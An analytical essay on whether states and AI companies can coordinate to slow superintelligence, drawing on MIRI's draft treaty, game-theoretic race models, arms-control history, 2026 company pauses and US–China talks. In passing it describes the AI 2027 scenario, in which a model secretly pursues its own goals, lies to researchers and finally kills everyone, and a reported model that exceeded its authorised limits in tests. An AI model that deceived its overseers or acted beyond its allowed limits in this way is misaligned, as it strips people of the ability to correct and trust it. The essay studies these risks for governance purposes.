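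### The case that agreement is attainable: MIRI's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, believes that superintelligence built on the current path would probably escape human control and could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI's governance team, describes how states could prevent this. The United States and China would lead a coalition that grows to include as many countries as possible. They would also form an Executive Council, which could admit other powers later.

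The draft limits training by the number of calculations a training run uses:

- The coalition prohibits runs above 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as many.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs need neither.

To check this, coalition governments would find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and inspect how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a leading Nvidia chip of 2023) outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a reasonable round figure, 16 would need about two years to reach the prohibited level but only about a week to reach the level that requires approval. Inspectors would therefore probably miss some medium-sized runs.

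Such limits also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10²² calculations, which needs no approval, would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. To keep verification equally strong, the coalition would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to less than one within three years. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

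Their best argument that states could agree is that very few have to agree at first. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, whereas a joint pause would probably gain a couple of years before anyone else did. Two powers that both took the danger seriously could use that time to bring in other states. They could offer security and access to AI for permitted uses, restrict chip exports to states that refused and impose sanctions on them, and disrupt a rogue project as a last resort. The two powers also wouldn't have to trust each other, because each would gather its own evidence of the other's compliance.

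Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement, the United States would give up its technological lead, everyone would forgo some useful AI, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse the powers to monitor chips and researchers. They also acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree. They therefore propose proceeding in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and argue that arms control has usually developed this way.

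The US–Soviet record supports the staged path but shows how slow it can be. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline. They banned most nuclear tests that August, but first limited their nuclear missiles in 1972. At the same pace, an AI incident channel agreed in 2026 would lead to limits on the leading developers in 2035.

An important deadline for the draft may already have passed. Scher and colleagues warned that states should stop before anyone trains AI that can substantially automate AI development, because after that they would have to control how people run existing systems as well as how they train new ones. METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests this point has arrived or is close, so an agreement signed in 2027 would probably need more intrusive monitoring than the draft contains.

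### The case that rivals will fail to coordinate

Ali Dasdan argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that developers' incentives explain why warnings from AI researchers haven't slowed development. He draws five conditions from game theory that together make coordination fail: there are many independent actors; each chooses between restraint and competition, and competing harms the others; competing is better for each actor whatever the rest do; all of them would be better off if everyone held back; and restraint is hard to enforce.

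A small game with invented numbers shows how these conditions interact. Six developers each decide whether to race. A developer that races gains 4 units but inflicts some expected harm on each of the six, including itself.

| Harm each racer does to every developer | What a developer does without an agreement | Result for each developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Races | Gains 1 |
| 1 | Races | Loses 2 |
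| 5 | Holds back | 0 |

Dasdan's conditions hold only in the middle row. A developer that races gains 4 units and does itself 1 unit of harm, so it comes out 3 units ahead whatever the others do. But if all six race, each loses 2 units. An agreement could prevent this if developers expected to lose more than 3 units by violating it. For example, if inspectors caught 30 percent of violators, the penalty would have to exceed 10 units.

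People who disagree about whether coordination is possible often disagree about the size of the harm. Someone in the top row sees no need to coordinate. MIRI is closer to the bottom row, and Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who understood the risk would find the political will to stop. But that understanding would have to be very widely shared. If five developers put the harm at 5 and a sixth wrongly puts it at 1, the sixth races and each of the others loses 5 units.

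Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who defects. Dasdan points out that this requires patient players who can see what others have done and whose encounters have no set end. These conditions are hard to meet in AI, because a company that expects superintelligence to give it a permanent lead has little reason to fear later punishment.

Dasdan goes further and claims that AI is harder to coordinate on than nuclear weapons were, by orders of magnitude. He compares AI with earlier arms control on eight dimensions:

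- strategic value
- whether civilian and military uses can be separated
- verification
- damage to a violator's reputation
- barriers to entry
- the availability of substitutes
- time scale
- whether economic and military motives point the same way

Dasdan's general point is persuasive, since no company could have sold nuclear warheads to ordinary businesses. But his "orders of magnitude" claim comes from an index he built himself, and difficulty has no natural unit. Nuclear rivalry also meets his five conditions, and states still managed to limit it. We can therefore conclude from the conditions that agreement will be difficult, but not that it will fail. The paper is a preliminary draft by one researcher.

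Dasdan's main empirical case is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on weapons. But a war is weak evidence of how rivals behave at peace. The nuclear agreements he counts as successes were between enemies who weren't fighting each other directly.

MIRI and Dasdan disagree most directly about facts. Dasdan lists low entry barriers and impossible verification among AI's disadvantages, whereas Scher and colleagues at MIRI consider verification practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. Each could be right about a different period. As long as dangerous capability requires a huge data centre, few parties can develop it and inspectors can find them. If the computing required keeps falling by two-thirds a year, Dasdan's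 description will become more accurate. For anyone who thinks agreement is possible at all, this strengthens the case for agreeing early.

### One body or several

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other international regimes to assess whether AI needs a central organisation. A central body could have more political power and spare governments the expense of attending many forums. But it could also be slow and brittle, and it would have to balance strict rules, which drive countries away, against loose ones, which achieve little. They concluded that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than having no central body.

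Several overlapping bodies can start work now, and a small group of willing countries can adopt stricter rules than the whole world would accept. If one body fails, the rest can carry on. Countries can also try different rules and copy what works. But a developer or government may look for the body with the weakest rules, though Cihon, Maas and Kemp note that being able to choose between bodies is sometimes healthy.

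The choice between one coordinated response and several competing ones depends on whether partial coverage brings partial benefits. An incident-reporting system that covers 80 percent of developers will collect most of the reports, and two competing systems will do little harm. A cap on training that covers 80 percent of developers may achieve almost nothing if one of the other developers builds the system the cap was meant to prevent. Overlapping bodies therefore suit testing standards and reporting, whereas a ban on superintelligence needs something close to a single set of limits.

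Overlapping bodies can also become rival blocs. In mid-November 2026 the United States and nine other countries reportedly signed a declaration on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that countries shouldn't divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles, according to the news site Jiemian (*外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, 2026).

### Three precedents

The Baruch Plan, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol fared very differently, and the six parts help to explain why.

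| Part | Baruch Plan | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared belief | Both superpowers feared the bomb, but Moscow also feared an American monopoly | Both superpowers wanted few nuclear states | Growing evidence linked CFCs to ozone loss |
| Few parties | Two mattered most | Two led, and most states followed | A few countries and companies made most CFCs |
| Verification | An international authority would run the dangerous plants | Inspectors check civil nuclear material | Countries report production, and scientists sample the air |
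| Enforcement | Punishment without a veto, which Moscow rejected | The Security Council, where vetoes apply | Limits on trade with outsiders |
| Benefits | Came too late for Moscow | Civil nuclear technology | Extra time and money for poorer countries |
| Durability | Never began | In force since 1970, with some defections | In force since 1989, and members have tightened it |

The closest precedent for a single world authority over AI is the American plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. It failed partly because the United States would dispose of its bombs only once international control was working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI authority would face the same problem, because the leading country would want inspections in place before it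 gave up its lead, and its rivals would want it to give up its lead first.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that two hostile powers, in this case the United States and the Soviet Union, can lead most of the world into an agreement when they want the same thing. Under Articles III and IV, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards and keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also didn't stop the arms race between the two powers, whose combined stockpile kept growing until the 1980s. A similar treaty for AI could keep dangerous models away from small states without stopping a race between the United States and China.

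Supporters of a global AI treaty often cite the Montreal Protocol because every UN member eventually joined it. Article 4 restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, and Article 5 gave developing countries ten more years to comply. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argued that the trade restrictions were crucial because they made it costly to stay out. Anyone can also look for violations by sampling the atmosphere. Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

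Air sampling can reveal secret CFC production but not a secret training run, although the run's electricity use may reveal it. CFC producers could also switch to substitutes, whereas a country that believes superintelligence will bring military dominance has no comparable alternative. MIRI's exemption for narrow AI, such as self-driving cars, is at best a partial substitute. The most useful feature of the Montreal Protocol to copy would be its restrictions on trade with non-members. Members of an AI agreement would trade chips only with one another, but this would work only while they made nearly all the advanced chips.

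### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the best-known company commitment to stop, its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is strong evidence that a company expects no benefit from holding back alone. The change does not show that Anthropic stopped believing in the danger, as its chief executive's proposal in September made clear.

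Several companies did slow down on their own that summer, mostly after trouble with their own systems:

- OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*.
- Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.
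- Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.
- In late September OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Dasdan's claim that competing is always the better choice is therefore too strong. A company will stop when it expects the next accident to hurt it directly. But none of these pauses depended on a rival also pausing, and those with known lengths lasted only weeks. They support the part of the assumption about belief but provide almost no evidence about verification, enforcement or durability.

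Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

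The matched pledge is the closest the companies came to coordination, but it concerns verification, and no company accepted a limit on its pace. Even its value for verification is uncertain. METR's assessment of Anthropic showed that outside evaluators can find important facts about a laboratory, but Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that an OpenAI executive deciding whether to slow down would have had to trust METR's summary. American competition law may also forbid rivals from agreeing to limit their output, so an agreement on pace might need government help.

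On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. That six companies could sign the same text suggests there are few enough parties within the United States to coordinate. However, the accord is voluntary, has no legal force, sets no limit on training and includes no Chinese company. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police".

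Belief in the danger seems to have spread since then. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that on November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that people could keep control of a vastly superhuman AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang's role at Meta makes his warning significant, given Zuckerberg's position in September. But Wang asked AI researchers to depart from their "default path" and did not commit Meta to a limit.

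### Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to begin new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials valued the talks for what they could reveal about China's progress and vulnerabilities. This gives a government good reason to talk even if it has no intention of accepting limits.

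China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of that month the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement that refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and schedules the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese statement refers to "AI" and schedules it "in November".

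An incident channel could prevent a war from starting by mistake. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if AI agents got into American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. After the Hugging Face incident, this is a practical concern. But a channel wouldn't stop anyone from building the systems that cause such incidents. It would also need a definition of "incident" and someone with authority at each end.

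Chinese participants appear to want more detail. In October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by the Chinese state broadcaster's account 玉渊谭天, suggested that the November talks should define serious risks and settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Consequences for failing to report would be a limited form of enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described more modest aims in a speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

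Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported a more general appeal from Xi to Trump for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

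VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. A narrower understanding from November 2024 was firmer, because both governments put in writing that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement is evidence that Trump and Xi share a worry about one use of AI, but it provides nothing on verification or enforcement, and it wouldn't slow the development of superintelligence even if both sides kept to it.

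On the same visit, Trump told other Pacific leaders that superintelligence was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His position is nearer the top row of the six-developer game than the bottom. Xi has called for more international cooperation on AI, but also for wider use of open-source models. Such models would be very hard to reconcile with MIRI's draft, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

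The United States also moved away from offering China benefits in exchange for restraint. On November 16, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Bessent described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it is building its own supply. If China succeeds, Washington will have less to offer in return for a limit, and inspectors will lose the concentrated supply chain that makes chips traceable.

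*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), reported that both governments had confirmed November 27 as the date of the exchange due by November. Whether it took place remains unconfirmed. Three days before that date, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese business site Caixin (财新网), Abiri proposed that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could enforce such requirements on its own companies, so a deal on them would need less cross-border inspection than a cap on training. It would miss dangerous systems that a company never releases.

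Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as quoted in The Straits Times. The events of the autumn have so far supported his view, but they also show that the two governments can keep talking during a dispute over chips, which the first stage of MIRI's path requires.

Much of this progress depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump assured Xi that their countries would stay out of trouble while the two of them led, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They expect to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. Trump's term ends in January 2029, but Scher and colleagues think the agreement they propose might have to last for decades.

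## Building scenarios with competing developers and states

US and Chinese leaders and the heads of AI companies act partly on guesses about what their rivals will do. A scenario that includes them needs more detail than one that uses a single global total, because its writer has to specify how each of them makes decisions.

### What to specify about each actor

Here is roughly the minimum for two actors, with invented entries.

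| | Leading American company | Chinese rival |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Profit, and keeping China from getting there first | Independence from American suppliers |
| Lead | Four months ahead | Four months behind |
| Information | Knows its own unreleased models and estimates the rival's from its products | Knows the American products and has stolen some research |
| Choice of precaution | Can test each new model for six weeks before using it | Can copy published safety methods, but has little computing capacity to spare for tests |
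| Response to others | Pauses after a serious accident if its lead is at least three months | Speeds up when the American company pauses |

An actor's response can depend on the other entries in the table. For example, under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, the company's willingness to pause depends on whether it has a significant lead. If the American company in the table had a lead of two months instead of four, it would no longer pause, even if its executives cared about safety as much as before.

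Formal models replace these entries with rules that are too simple to predict what OpenAI or Beijing will do but make it easy to see which assumption produces a result.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

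A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the lower safety makes its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

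s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if μ is at least en. Since s is the chance that the winner's AI works, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

Armstrong and his colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
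|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Every case in the table is safer with less enmity and fewer teams. Armstrong and his colleagues therefore suggest building trust between groups and merging them into joint projects. The one exception they found is that more teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

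The most surprising result in "Racing to the Precipice" is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins but cuts its safety just enough to stop the runner-up from challenging it. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. If e is 0.5, a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. The team might have been more careful if it hadn't known that a rival was so close.

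This is a reason for caution about publishing laboratories' capability scores, but not a reason to oppose inspections under an agreement. Each team in the model chooses its safety level once and can't react to what the others do, so the teams can't make promises of restraint that an inspector could catch them breaking.

### When racing prevails

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers advancing towards a goal. In each round, each developer takes either a safe or an unsafe step. An unsafe step covers s times as much ground as a safe one and avoids the cost of precautions. The first developer to reach the goal takes the prize, and they split it if they tie. A developer that takes unsafe steps has a probability p of a setback that destroys everything it has gained.

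In the model, some developers always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Developers tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more, so successful strategies spread.

The table gives each developer's average gain per unit of time, assuming that unsafe steps are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and that the prize is large and near enough that the cost of precautions hardly matters. A safe developer that won alone would earn 1.

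| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |

Two unsafe developers each earn s(1 − p)/2, and two safe ones each earn 1/2. Safety is therefore better for both when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is about 0.33 here.

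Safe play spreads only if it also earns more against a mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A developer equally likely to face either kind earns an average of 1/4 by playing safe and 3s(1 − p)/4 by playing unsafe. Safe play earns more only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78. When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe play prevails even though both developers would be better off playing safe. Copying a rival's last move doesn't help in a race this short, because a developer that takes even one safe step against an unsafe rival falls behind and loses the prize.

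The same payoffs suggest that different parts of this range call for different policies. At a 50 percent risk, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does, so an agreement needs penalties. At 70 percent, a developer facing a safe rival does slightly better by staying safe (0.50 against 0.45), so a believable assurance that the rival will stay safe might be enough. For s = 1.5, safe play becomes the better response to a safe rival at a risk of about 67 percent.

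When Han and his colleagues describe a race as "early", they mean that the prize is close, not that governments have acted early. In a scenario, this would mean transformative AI arrives in 2028 instead of 2040. An "early" race could easily have late governance, since governments would have little time to write rules.

In the model, letting both developers race is the better choice when the risk is below 33 percent. But this basic version includes only the developers' own gains and losses. If a setback could kill people who had no share in the prize, a much smaller risk would justify requiring safety.

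In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a similar race. Unsafe steps were again 1.5 times as fast, and a player's risk of a setback grew with the share of unsafe steps, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. If the thresholds carried over exactly, each maximum would fall in a different zone, and players would play much more safely at 90 percent than at 60. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at higher risk, but they found no significant difference between 60 and 90 percent. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

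When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose an unsafe step after their opponent had done so, and this held across several statistical models. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made players significantly safer in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and the effect depended on what the player had just done. The experiment therefore gives scenario writers better evidence that actors copy a rival's unsafe choices than that actors who are behind will always take risks.

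States might race even if they expect a net loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which deploying first has a negative expected value but deploying second is worse. For example, if leading were worth −2 and following −5, each state would try to lead. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave these payoffs unchanged. That seems right when a state would gain by racing against a rival that has stopped, but the 70 percent row above shows a dangerous race in which it would not.

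### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing games use people's decisions in place of the model's rules. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about a race to advanced AI. Three facilitators ran the games for a total of almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024.

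Players usually form four teams, two for governments (the United States and China) and two for technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years and works as follows:

1. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either choice secret.
2. All teams commit before they learn what the others have chosen.
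3. The facilitator decides what happens, taking account of each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power, and sometimes rolls dice.

The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which corresponds to Karnofsky's original definition of transformative AI. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, and safety research improves the odds. If teams have signed a treaty, the facilitator can privately ask each one whether it will comply. Cheating is harder if players have put more work into verification.

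Players in these games rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually defected. Governments and companies tended to form an American bloc and a Chinese bloc. In quite a few games, the losing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. Negotiations that began near the end, under time pressure, usually failed to satisfy both sides. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years and then signed treaties with strong verification.

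Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. They also report that players sometimes paused development before reaching that level, often with good results. These games are modest evidence for governing AI early, before developers can deploy such systems.

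### What players can and cannot show

If all 43 games had reached deployment and we treat them as independent trials, the absence of any delay would be statistically compatible with a true delay rate of up to about 7 percent. But that rate would apply only to these players under these rules. The game sets conditions for winning, and players face no real consequences for gambling with an imaginary world. Real executives have reputations, employees and legal liabilities to consider. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a much less powerful system than the game's final technology, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in tests.

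Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what players' actions achieved and wrote the study. They completed a written record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, although real progress later came closer to the game's pace. Smaller companies appeared only as outside shocks, even though start-ups were producing some of the best AI systems.

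Who the participants were matters most for conclusions about rivalry. They tended to be young, educated and affluent, and from Europe and North America, and many worked on AI or were training to do so. None of the games took place in China. The facilitators observed that players representing the Chinese government usually took safety seriously and behaved more predictably than those representing the United States. This reflects how such players imagine the Chinese government, which may differ from how it would behave.

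Workshops with officials can correct some of this. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has held one on AI scenarios with the Canadian government. A Canadian official knows better than a student which department would object to a treaty and for how long it might object. But officials in Ottawa still have to guess what Chinese leaders would accept, and they may hesitate to act out their own department's failure in front of colleagues.

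A game can show that a sequence of events is possible, and it can expose a flaw in a plan. If players find a way to cheat on a treaty within an hour, its drafters should fix the text, however likely or unlikely a real government is to try the same thing. But a game can't establish how likely a treaty is to fail. Organisers could test whether a particular clause helps by running many games that differ only in that clause and assigning players to them at random, which Intelligence Rising did not do.

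### AI 2027 and closer rivals

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known written scenario of rival developers, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It was intended as a prediction, not a recommended course of action.

According to the summary of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain automates its own programming in 2027 and China steals its best model. OpenBrain's AI then develops goals of its own. Researchers find that it has been lying to them about work that could expose those goals, and the news leaks. A small group of executives and defence officials must decide whether to continue or go back to a weaker model. The evidence is frightening but inconclusive, China is only a few months behind, and the decision-makers would lose power by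 slowing down.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | OpenBrain continues | OpenBrain returns to a model that people can monitor |
| Role of the US government | Uses the AI throughout the military and government | Merges the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers |
| What happens with China | Competition justifies ever wider use of the AI | The two superintelligences make a deal after both exist |
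| Outcome | The AI kills everyone with a biological weapon | An American committee controls the aligned superintelligence and uses it largely well |

In the slowdown ending, governance comes late, and the response is competitive rather than coordinated until the final bargain. There is no treaty before superintelligence arrives. The United States gains time by concentrating the country's computing power in one project, which removes OpenBrain's domestic rivals, and it gets a good deal from China because American AI is stronger. The ending also depends on the good behaviour of a few people whom nobody could remove.

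Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The two endings are therefore two plausible stories, and a planner can't infer from them how often a decision to slow down would end well.

By early 2026, several companies seemed to be competing for the lead. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind at the start of 2027. It also changes the episode in which OpenBrain shuts down its misaligned model.

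The smaller gap matters to a planner because it makes both safety work and government intervention harder. A company with a nine-month lead could spend six months on safety and still be ahead, but one with a one-month lead would be overtaken almost at once if it did the same. A government that wanted to merge the American projects would have to deal with three companies that each had a realistic hope of winning. If two of them had built misaligned systems, shutting down one would not be enough.

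### Scenarios sorted by political response

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, start with what governments do instead of with one company's crisis. They work at MIRI, whose draft agreement would put their preferred scenario into practice, and they describe four possible responses to advanced AI:

- In **Off Switch and Halt**, countries build the ability to monitor and stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use it.
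- In **US National Project**, the American government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over its development worldwide.
- In **Light-Touch**, private companies continue with little government intervention.
- In **Threat of Sabotage**, countries hold one another back by threatening to damage any project that gets too far ahead.

They rate how much of each major risk every scenario involves.

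| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in of values or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements. They list the difficulty of implementing a halt separately, so the low ratings in the top row seem to apply to a world where countries have already achieved one. A government choosing a policy also needs to know what happens if it tries for a halt and fails. It might have spent two years negotiating while a rival raced ahead, or it might have built monitoring systems that help in every other scenario.

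Barnett and Scher also describe how one scenario could turn into another. For example, a national project could discover that its strategy is too dangerous and seek an agreement. They doubt that Light-Touch can last, because governments will probably step in once AI becomes important to their armed forces and economies. The initial response may therefore be a poor predictor of the response five years later.

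RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) instead organises eight scenarios by how centralised the development of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) is, and considers which countries would gain or lose power. Centralisation is useful for studying who ends up dominant. But like the Centre for Future Generations' concentration axis, it leaves open how the leaders behave towards each other, so a planner has to specify that separately.

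### Restraint through threatened sabotage

Rivals can restrain one another without agreeing to anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that saw a rival approaching AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to sabotage its project if it didn't.

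An invented example shows what the threat requires. Suppose a state values a successful superintelligence project at 10 units and would lose 6 if a rival sabotaged it. The rival detects the project with probability d and, having detected it, disables it with probability k. Racing pays as long as

(1 − dk) × 10 > dk × 6,

which means that dk must be below 0.625. If d and k are both 90 percent, dk is 0.81 and the threat deters the project. If better secrecy cuts detection to 60 percent, dk falls to 0.54 and the state goes ahead.

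Barnett and Scher's main objection is that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace only if states can see into one another's projects and damage them. Both will become harder if training needs fewer chips. The projects' security must also be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough to let rival governments spy and interfere. A company that improves its security to stop theft could therefore weaken the deterrent.

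Escalation is the other danger. Losing teams in Intelligence Rising attacked the leader, which suggests that threats to do so can be credible, but the attacks often destabilised the game. A government that lost a data centre to an attack might not accept that the attacker was only preserving a balance. Deterrence also fails if the two sides disagree about how close a project is to the forbidden level, which is likely when much of the evidence is secret.

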